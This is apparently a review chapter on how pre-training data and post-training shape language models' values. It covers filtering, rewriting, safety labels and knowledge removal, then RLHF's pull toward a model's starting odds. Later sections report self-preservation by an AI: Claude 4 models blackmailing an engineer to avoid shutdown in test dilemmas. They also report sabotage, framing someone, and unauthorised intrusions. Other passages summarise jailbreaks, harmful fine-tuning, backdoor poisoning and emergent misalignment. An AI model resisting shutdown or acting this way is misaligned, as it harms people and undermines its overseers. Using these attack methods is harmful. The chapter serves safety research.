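*Conditional training* keeps the bad text but marks it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, split each document into sentences, or into lines if it was computer code. Software gave each piece a reward. If the reward reached a threshold, the researchers put a "good" marker in front of the piece, and otherwise a "bad" one. The model then learned to predict the markers and the text together, by maximising

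log P(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

where x₁ is the first piece of the document, c₁ is its marker, and so on. To get good text from the finished model, a user starts it off with the "good" marker.

Suppose 30% of the replies on a forum are insults, and the software marks 90% of the insults and 5% of the polite replies as bad. About 4% of the replies marked good are then insults, so a model given the "good" marker should write insults about 4% of the time. A model trained only on the replies marked good would write insults at the same rate, but it would have had less text to learn from and few examples of insults.

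Korbak and colleagues tried the method on three tasks: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the standard style guide. On the first task, the average probability that the model's output was offensive, as estimated by a classifier, fell from 1.41% to 0.11%. Models trained this way did about as well as ordinary ones on tests of language understanding, though the one trained on code was worse at writing working programs. Removing low-scoring documents also worked well and gave the best results on code style, but for code and personal information it reduced general ability more than any other method they tried.

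They also tested whether developers could save effort by using the rewards only late in training. A model trained with markers from the start produced 1.3 items of personal information per 1,000 characters. Introducing the rewards halfway through gave 1.8 at best, and introducing them for the last tenth gave 2.3 at best. Starting early also made models harder to attack. When another language model searched for prompts that would draw out personal information, the model trained with markers throughout leaked as much after ten rounds as a fine-tuned model did after one. The leakage was still increasing after ten rounds, so the protection was only partial.

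These models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens, about 1/1,800 of Olmo 3's pre-training mix. The "human preferences" in the paper's title came from a classifier of toxic comments, a detector of personal information and a style checker. Korbak and colleagues used the same software to measure the results, so a model that was offensive in ways the classifier misses would have looked harmless. They compared the method with supervised fine-tuning because their attempts at reinforcement learning did not give competitive results. The experiment therefore doesn't show that labelling text works better than RLHF as companies practise it.

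### Rewriting harmful text

Rewriting a web page can remove harmful content while keeping the facts. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to score web pages from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3 in an educational style, for example as podcasts or classroom lectures. The pages that scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and then articles that teach a moral lesson. The researchers also inserted a warning marker throughout unsafe text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure drops the half of the possible continuations where this marker is most likely to come next.

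The models had 1.7 billion parameters, and their post-training included examples of refusing harmful requests. After this training, nearly all of them refused such requests, regardless of their pre-training text. Differences between the models appeared only when the researchers trained them further on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety.

| Pre-training text | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
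|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Warning markers added | About 8% |

Adding the warning markers only during fine-tuning left the figure at about 30%, so using them in pre-training made a large difference. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it except the ordinary web text, so the table can't show how much each kind of text contributes by itself. Moral lessons might have had a larger or smaller effect without the refusals.

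Rewriting can also remove evidence about people. One page in the study shows a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, with a note that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of history connected to racism. The opening of this conversation teaches a moral lesson but omits the postcards' popularity, which is the page's best evidence of what many people then found acceptable. Maini and colleagues tested the models' general knowledge, safety and willingness to help, but not whether rewriting had made the models worse at predicting what people think.

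### Safety verdicts inside the text

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) kept the original text and inserted short comments on it. They divided each document into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to judge whether each was safe. After a safe passage they added the word "Safe". After an unsafe one they added "Unsafe", the type of harm, and a marker that ends the text, so that the model would learn to stop when it detected that it was writing something harmful. They used the same format in post-training, where every response began with a verdict on the user's request.

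To find out which stage mattered, the researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with verdicts in one stage, both or neither. All the models also had ordinary safety training. The researchers tested them with two attacks. In one, they wrote the first few characters of a harmful answer and let the model continue. In the other, a program searched for a string of characters that would make the model comply when added to a request. This table shows how often the models complied.

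| Where the model saw verdicts | Answer started by the attacker | Added string, DirectHarm4 requests | Added string, AdvBench requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pre-training only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from post-training. Verdicts in the pre-training text didn't help on their own, perhaps because nothing led the model to keep producing them once it was acting as an assistant. But they made post-training more effective, cutting the remaining failures by 41% to 79%.

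Including verdicts in both stages reduced the model's ability only slightly. It averaged 46.8% on six tests of general knowledge and common sense, compared with 47.6% for the ordinary model, and followed instructions about as well. It caught 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the model trained on verdicts only in post-training, though slightly more of its warnings were false alarms. The gap between these two models narrowed somewhat in larger versions, up to 4 billion parameters, so much larger models may gain less from verdicts in pre-training.

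The protection depends on who controls the model. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmful examples, it complied with 79.5% of harmful requests. It complied with only 7% when they mixed in about 30 of its original training examples and prompted it to begin with a verdict. A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can take both measures, but the method offers little protection if anyone can download the model and retrain it without them.

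Li and colleagues also tested the finished model from Maini and colleagues. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it complied with over 75% of harmful requests, or over 60% with the search procedure. It scored only 13% on a test of following instructions, compared with 27% for Li and colleagues' ordinary model. Li and colleagues attribute the low score to the model refusing too many harmless requests. Maini and colleagues had found little or no such loss in their own tests. The two models also had different post-training, which may explain part of the gap.

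### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some text is dangerous because of the facts it contains, not the attitudes it expresses. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They measured what the models knew with a public multiple-choice test of related but fairly harmless facts. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version of the test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

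A language model listed key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Most training documents contained fewer than two of these terms, and the researchers kept those documents without further checks. The strictest filter removed all the others, about 8% of the documents in pre-training. The alternative was to pass them to a small classifier, and even then filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

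The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, did no better than chance on the harder version of the test, and about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of text about the removed topics, in about 10,000 steps, and they still did much worse on those topics than the unfiltered model. A few hundred steps usually undo earlier defences. For example, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid *circuit breaking*, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Post-training seems to leave most of the knowledge in place, where further training can uncover it, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

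But 10,000 steps is not much of an obstacle in itself, since each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get, and note that the makers of the test and its accompanying documents spent over $200,000 on them. That expense may deter an amateur but is less likely to stop a well-funded group, especially as much of the removed text was publicly available.

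Filtering fails when someone puts the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document for a model could also read it themselves. That is less reassuring if the model can explain a paper its user doesn't understand, or combine many papers into a plan.

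The researchers also tried replacing the missing facts with deliberately false ones in synthetic documents. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the test. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### Knowledge that developers can switch off

A filter that removes knowledge a terrorist could use would also remove some that vaccine researchers need. Anthropic, which has experimented with filtering information about weapons out of pre-training text, calls the method "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. Training a separate model for each kind of user would solve this problem but cost too much.

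In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead put sensitive knowledge in parts of a single model that developers can switch off. They add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. When the training text is about virology, the main network and the virology module together predict the next token. Training on this text always adjusts the module but adjusts the main network only some of the time (half the time in one experiment), so most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module. When the text is ordinary, a random module is sometimes active too, so that the main network learns to work with or without the modules. Developers can later remove a subject by deleting its module.

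The researchers scored each model by how far through its training an ordinary model was when it predicted the same text equally well. A score of 0.6 means that the model does as well as the ordinary one did 60% of the way through. In a test on children's stories, a model with the module for stories about aliens scored 0.99 on alien stories. With the module for stories about deadlines switched off, it scored 0.61 on deadline stories, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without any deadline stories.

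As the 0.65 shows, a model that has read no stories about deadlines still predicts such stories fairly well, because other stories teach it most of the language it needs. A low score therefore means the model is less familiar with a subject, but doesn't establish whether the model lacks a particular dangerous fact.

The method also worked about as well as filtering on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, which stood in for private code. Four modules give 16 possible combinations from one training run, while filtering would need 16 runs. The method also handles missing labels better. When half of the text had no label, filtering treated that half as ordinary text and let the dangerous parts through, but the modules still absorbed much of the specialised knowledge. However, the researchers removed these labels at random, and real labelling mistakes may follow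 a pattern, such as missing most dangerous text in one language.

Among models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger ones fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subject. Roland and colleagues say the larger models were still better at that subject than the smaller ones in absolute terms. The attacks were mild, using about half a million tokens of fine-tuning, around 1/600 of the amount in the tests by O'Brien and colleagues.

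Anthropic has not used the method in its commercial models, and nobody has yet worked out how to turn a model built this way into a chatbot. The full model still contains the modules, so someone who stole it would also get the dangerous knowledge. A developer would have to delete the modules before publishing a model.

### Ignorance and discernment

Filtering helps when a model shouldn't know something, but a model that is supposed to avoid harm also has to recognise it. If someone asked for a friendly message telling an elderly man that his bank needs his password, a model that had never read about fraud might well write it, because nothing in the wording is rude or violent.

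This may be why Maini and colleagues got worse results when they trained only on the safest pages. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports a similar result for toxic language. Models pre-trained on more toxic text were better at identifying toxicity, and their internal representations separated it more clearly from other features. These models wrote more toxic text at first but were easier to train or steer away from it. Beyond a certain amount, though, more toxic text made models harder to steer again.

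O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering worked for biology but not for toxicity because dangerous technical facts are precise and appear in few documents, so a filter can remove nearly all of them. Tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help a criminal require no special knowledge, and a model can pick them up from almost any text. In support, they tested filtered models from Maini and colleagues and found that these did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The explanation is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis. The experiments differed in model size, filters and attacks, so something other than the difference between facts and tendencies may explain the results.

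Even when a filter removes facts, a model can still learn them if other text implies them. Li and colleagues built an artificial world in which invented drugs cause certain outcomes, some of them dangerous. They treated a statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as useful information about side effects, but treated naming a drug when asked for one that causes heart failure as harmful. They removed every text that went from a dangerous outcome to a drug, trained a small model on the rest and taught it to refuse harmful questions. When they wrote the start of its answer, the model still named the correct drug for 31% of these questions. After harmless fine-tuning, it did so for 43%. The model could work backwards from outcomes to drugs because it had been trained on text describing what each drug does.

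Removing every mention of dangerous outcomes almost eliminated the problem, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%. Part of that fall was inevitable because some of the legitimate questions were about side effects. With the narrower filter and safety verdicts, accuracy was 75% and the attacks worked only 7.6% and 2.2% of the time. O'Brien and colleagues may have succeeded with biology because their filter was broad enough to remove most of the text a model could have used to work out the rest.

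Outside this artificial world, a doctor may have a good reason to ask which drugs cause heart failure. Filtering is based only on the document, so it can't account for who will later ask about its contents, or why. It therefore makes most sense to filter narrow technical knowledge that few people need and keep accounts of cruelty and fraud, preferably with some sign of how people judge them. Developers also have to choose whether to filter or keep text about AI.

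Filters also make mistakes, which may affect some writers more than others. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier findings that filtering can amplify social biases. Suppose a community writes 5% of the text in a collection, and a filter removes 20% of its harmless writing because of its slang, but only 2% of everyone else's. The community's share falls to 4.1%, and the model has less text from which to learn what the community's members value. Developers could check for this bias by measuring how often a filter removes harmless text from different groups.

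### Planted documents

Because developers collect training text from the web, people can publish documents designed to change how a model behaves. This is called *data poisoning*. In research on data poisoning, the attacker usually tries to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor can pass every safety test that doesn't include the trigger.

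*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed almost the same across models of different sizes. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and were trained on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models safer. Under that assumption, an attacker would have needed about 43 times as many poisoned documents for the largest collection as for the smallest.

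If an attacker needed only 300 documents of 1,000 tokens each, those documents would make up 0.005% of the smallest collection and about 0.0001% of the largest. A filter that caught 99% of them would help, because the attacker would have to publish 30,000 documents to get 300 through. But an attacker can test documents against publicly available filters before publishing them.

A small number of documents can create a backdoor, probably because the trigger appears almost nowhere else, so the rest of the training text doesn't counteract it. General attitudes should be harder to shift than a response to a rare phrase, though this experiment didn't test them. For example, 300 essays praising lying might not make a model dishonest, since millions of other pages show how people feel about lying.

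Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, so collecting human answers doesn't fully protect against poisoned web pages. A company that trains on its users' conversations and ratings lets strangers contribute to its data, and a fairly small group might be able to plant a backdoor.

### Text that no person wrote

Many methods for making pre-training text safer also reduce the share of it written by people. Maini and colleagues released 100 billion tokens of rewritten pages, as many as Li and colleagues used for their models' entire pre-training. Most of Olmo 3's midtraining mix came from sources its developers label synthetic. Machine-written text also gets into training data unintentionally, because people publish what chatbots write for them, and its share of the web is likely to grow as chatbots become more widely used.

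Text written by a model is less direct evidence of human values than text written by a person, because it also reflects the model's mistakes and whatever its developers rewarded. The safety labels that Li and colleagues inserted have the same weakness. They came from a classifier with 0.6 billion parameters, so any systematic errors it made became part of what the new model learned about harm.

Errors could also build up from one model to the next. Language models tend to exaggerate the majority view on divisive questions, as Russo and colleagues found with moral dilemmas. Suppose 60% of people approve of some behaviour, but a model writes approvingly about it 80% of the time. If the model writes half of the next collection's text on the subject and people write the rest, 70% of that text will be approving. A new model trained on it would overestimate people's approval by ten percentage points.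 If the new model also exaggerated the majority view, its writing would make the following collection even less accurate.

Machine-written text can still be useful. The refusals and moral lessons in Maini and colleagues' study appear to have made their models safer, and nobody could have paid people to write that much. But a later developer could mistake such text for a record of what people think. To reduce this risk, developers could adapt conditional training by marking text as human-written or machine-written, so that a model could learn from both without confusing them. They can easily do this for text they generate themselves, but for most of the web they would have to guess.

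## What remains of pre-training after post-training

Developers can add text to the pre-training data or remove it, but post-training then changes how the model behaves before users interact with it. Both routes to human values therefore shape the same network. For RLHF, a simple formula describes how the two combine.

### Starting odds and rewards

RLHF usually rewards a model for high-scoring responses and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. As Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) set out in *Value Drifts*, the aim is in effect to maximise

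average reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

where β is the strength of the penalty. (In the Boltzmann model, β was something else, the reliability of a person's choices.) The best trade-off gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward/β)

This is the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues used to study sycophancy, with 1/β in place of s. To see where it comes from, take a model that can only do A or B. Shifting a little probability from B to A gains the difference between their rewards. The cost in penalty is β times the distance that the log-odds of A have already moved. Training should stop when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when

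ln(new odds of A) = ln(starting odds of A) + (reward of A − reward of B)/β

Suppose a model initially admits 1% of its mistakes and hides the rest. The log-odds of admitting a mistake are −4.6, so the reward for admitting one must exceed the reward for hiding it by 4.6β to raise the rate to 50%, and by 9.2β to raise it to 99%. If the model initially admits only one mistake in 10,000, reaching 50% already requires a difference of 9.2β.

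The Bradley-Terry formula converts these numbers into raters' choices. If β is 1, a model that starts out honest 1% of the time becomes honest half the time only if raters prefer honesty 99 times in 100. If β is 0.1, they need to prefer it only 61 times in 100. Pre-training therefore acts like a prior and the raters' choices like evidence, which counts for more when β is smaller.

### Where real training departs from the formula

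The formula describes the model that perfect training would produce, but real training can reward only responses that the model actually gives. If a model admits one mistake in 10,000 and developers sample 5,000 responses in which it could admit one, there is a 61% chance that none of them will contain an admission. In that case, even a huge reward for honesty has no effect.

Training also stops before it reaches the optimum. Bhatia and colleagues found that a larger β kept models closer to their starting point under PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, as the formula predicts. They report the opposite for direct preference optimisation, although it is based on the same formula. One possible reason is that β also scales the updates in direct preference optimisation, so a run with a small β may end before the model has moved far. They also tested SimPO, which has no penalty for moving away from the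 starting model.

The starting model is seldom the base model, because developers usually fine-tune on example responses first. Its odds of giving each response therefore already reflect those examples. The optimum is only as good as the reward, which may contain all the errors that raters make.

The most important gap is that the formula does not determine how the model responds to prompts unlike any in training. That depends on how the model generalises from both its pre-training and its post-training.

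### When a model's stated opinions change

Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' answers to contested questions during post-training. They took 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, from PRISM, the dataset of scored chatbot conversations. At many points in training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and reported 92% agreement.

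Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' answers quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. The WildChat dataset contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant responses were neutral. A small Llama model trained on it became 38 percentage points more likely to give neutral answers about immigration, and that likelihood was close to its peak after 9% of the training. The same base model trained on Alpaca, a machine-written dataset in which 67% of relevant responses were supportive, became 15 points more likely to support immigration. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political opinions.

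Preference tuning on two popular datasets usually changed the answers less. In these datasets, the better and worse responses tend to take the same stance and differ mainly in style. The formula then predicts little change, because the relative odds of two stances don't change if both get the same reward. But supportive answers on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, which is more than Alpaca's effect on immigration, so the researchers understate the effect when they call it minimal.

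The researchers then had a model write a supportive and an opposed response to each of 9,453 prompts, and trained on these pairs, always marking the same side as better. PPO still had almost no effect on the Llama model's answers about immigration. Direct preference optimisation greatly increased support when the labels favoured support, but when they favoured opposition, which the model had rarely expressed after fine-tuning, it moved the model only part of the way. The results therefore depended on the starting odds, as the formula predicts.

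These results are evidence against the idea that pre-training fixes a model's values, since ordinary instruction data can rapidly change the opinions the model states. However, the study covers only models of up to 8 billion parameters answering questions in a chat. It can't show how a model acts in situations that its fine-tuning examples did not cover.

### Whether models drift back

A change that post-training makes quickly may also be easy to undo. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) argues that models tend to return to what they learned in pre-training, a property it calls *elasticity*. The paper treats a language model as a text compressor, because predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so learning new text makes it slightly worse at compressing the old text.

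"Language Models Resist Alignment" proves that, under certain assumptions, new training worsens a model's fit to each older dataset at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If there is 1,000 times as much pre-training text as alignment data, a little new training worsens the fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as fast as the fit to the pre-training text. The paper compares this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more.

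The theorem is a poor model of post-training in one important way. It assumes the model learns from all the data together, so only the amounts matter, but developers train on alignment data last. Order can matter a lot, as it did when Tice and colleagues put their documents at the end of training.

Ji and colleagues also tested two predictions. The first is that models resist changes to their pre-training behaviour. They saved three versions of each model at successive points in fine-tuning, then trained later versions on earlier versions' responses and earlier versions on later versions' responses. Training later versions on earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. But the differences ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, so some were negligible, and the earlier versions' responses may have been easier to predict.

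The second prediction is that models rebound. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe responses, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe responses were safer at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the models nearing their pre-training behaviour. Safety initially dropped faster in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

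Unsafe examples would make a model less safe even if it had no tendency to return to earlier habits, so harmless training is a fairer test of the theory. Two results from the previous section fit the theory better. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, and training on school mathematics made models that had learned to refuse harmful requests comply again. These results are good evidence that some safety training is shallow, but they don't show that the relative size of the datasets is the reason.

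### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, harmful fine-tuning brings out behaviour that its examples don't contain. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

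The security-course result suggests that the model had learned something about the kind of character who writes insecure code. Suppose the odds are initially 10,000 to 1 that the assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious. A well-meaning assistant hides a security hole in someone's program once in 1,000 times, and a malicious one does so half the time. One example cuts the odds to 20 to 1, and a second reverses them, to 25 to 1 in favour of malice. In a security course, either character would write the code because the teacher asked for it, so the examples don't change the odds. A malicious character would also give bad answers about politics or crime, which explains why the misbehaviour spreads.

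There is some evidence of such characters inside models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. A "toxic persona" feature most strongly controlled the misbehaviour and could predict whether a model would show it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes this feature as responding to quotes from morally questionable characters in pre-training data. The bad character was as easy to displace as the good one had been, since fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

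Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, investigated what kind of text these features come from. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which 17% to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then looked for features that could cause the same behaviour on their own. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3, without any harmful training, made 62% of the model's answers misaligned. Randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect in the three models where they were tested.

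They then searched a million web pages that the Olmo team had collected for pre-training. The pages that activated the harmful features most strongly were often about villains, domination or manipulation. But fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably make models misaligned, and often made them incoherent. Fine-tuning worked better when GPT-4o mini first turned the pages into questions and answers. After training on these, 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% when the questions and answers came from random pages.

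One explanation is that the model had already learned the character in pre-training, and the question-and-answer format linked it to the assistant's role. Another is that machine-written text has some property that human text lacks. The evidence for a link to pre-training is also indirect, because the four models' own training data are not public. A direct test would be to remove text about villains from pre-training and check whether the features still form.

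Nadaf found that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model contained a similar structure before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking the structure during fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the model without this fine-tuning raised the share to as much as 45.4%. However, blocking also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the examples, so it did not target misalignment alone. Nadaf also extracted the structure from a model that had already been through post-training, so it may not have come from pre-training.

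Another of Nadaf's results fits poorly with the idea that the model infers a malicious author. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of the Qwen model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The security-course framing therefore gave no protection in this model, although the first training step pushed slightly harder towards misalignment with the insecure version.

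The misbehaviour may not come from a single coherent character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model, the theory that post-training picks out one character, doesn't predict how coherent that character will be. Developers could look for a consistent bad character and suppress it, but a model that can't keep to any character would be much harder to predict.

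### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

A model may also fall back on characters from pre-training even when nobody has trained it on anything harmful. In fictional dilemmas that Anthropic used as tests in 2025, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or training in other skills might have encouraged it. The third explanation is that safety training might have left a gap, so the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in that story to do.

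The researchers concluded that the misconduct came largely from a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, while in the tests the model worked on its own with tools. The model also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good conduct was partly tied to the name. Training the base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct, even though the stories weren't written to match the tests. Further reinforcement learning also improved the models' behavior, which it should not have done if the rewards were causing the problem.

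The researchers first generated tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did nothing wrong. This barely helped. They then added instructions to the prompt, such as to be open and to oppose deception, generated new responses, and deleted the instructions before training. The AI made the same choice in these responses but was more likely to discuss the ethical reasons for it.

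The third method was to train the model on giving advice. Here the user faces the dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant helps them think it through. The table shows the average rate of misconduct on three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 22% |
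| Good choices in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good choices with ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas that resembled the tests. Nearly all of the benefit depended on the last step in producing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without that step, misconduct was 19%. The content of the responses therefore mattered more than the choice to train on advice. It is less certain that the reasons caused the benefit, because rewriting may have improved the responses in other ways.

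The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on situations close to a test can make the test less useful without fixing misbehavior in other situations.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model expected of AIs before it learned to be an assistant. They trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, then on a small set of ordinary conversations. On the blackmail test alone, misconduct fell from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories were about everyday difficulties, such as handling a tense conversation or setting boundaries, and described the character's thoughts as well as its actions. The researchers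 don't know whether this detail matters or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would work as well.

Documents also taught the constitution's contents better than question-and-answer conversations with the same information. The researchers suspect this is because a model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas conversations may teach it that the assistant makes things up when asked about this subject.

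In another experiment, with a smaller model, the advantage from the documents lasted through reinforcement learning on safety tasks. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations also made the model improve faster on the dilemmas, even though it never needed the tools. This fits the diagnosis, since the original safety training had lacked tools.

### How much the Claude results prove

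Anthropic tested its own models with its own methods, and much of the training data is not public. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other companies may get different results. As a precaution, they used models whose pre-training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it could not have appeared in their pre-training data.

The researchers also inferred the cause of the blackmail from what reduced it. They suggest that the model learned from science fiction to expect AIs to behave badly, but they didn't test this by training a model without science fiction. Stories about good AIs might reduce blackmail whatever its cause. The effect of the name might also have a different explanation, because safety training may have taught the model how Claude behaves without teaching it that other AIs should behave the same way. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when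 asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

Anthropic's documents had a lasting effect, whereas OpenAI's documents about good and bad AIs had mostly lost their effect after reinforcement learning. This may be because the documents were different, and because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded safe behaviour, while OpenAI's models had no later safety training to reinforce the documents' effect.

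Claude Opus 4.5 scored a perfect 0% on Anthropic's tests of these dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee safety elsewhere, and they were right to be cautious. In July 2026, two months after their report, Anthropic disclosed unauthorised intrusions by Claude models. Testing a model for blackmail, sabotage and false accusations provides little evidence about whether it will break into computer systems. The intrusions don't show that the new training was useless, because nobody knows what the same models would have done without it.

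### When later examples contradict the documents

Training on documents before fine-tuning is most useful if it can settle questions that the fine-tuning examples leave open, as it did in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) confirmed the basic effect in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* but found it easy to overturn.

Researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AIs that follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had the fewest voyages that year and ignores cost. Another described AIs that choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained each model on 190 million tokens of one kind of document, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter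 90% of the time, and the model trained on the other set chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

Next the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents. The first model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. So few examples could have this effect because all the others fit both motives and so couldn't show the models which one to follow. A company's post-training data could easily contain that many contradictions, for instance where raters rewarded flattery that the company's written principles forbid.

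The documents also helped somewhat with rules that never came up in fine-tuning. The researchers trained models on examples that clearly followed five of the charter's rules and tested them on two others. The documents about the charter raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model, which had 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains shrank when the documents described the two rules without showing any AI applying them, which is a problem for developers who hope to use documents to teach behaviour they can't demonstrate.

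Reinforcement learning weakened the effect as well. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheaper crew.

These experiments used artificial tasks, mostly with one training run per condition, and companies may have better methods. The results fit Anthropic's finding that documents work best when combined with good examples. They also show that asking a model about its values can be an unreliable way to check them. The model that followed the charter 13% of the time endorsed it in conversation about as often as the one that followed it 90% of the time.
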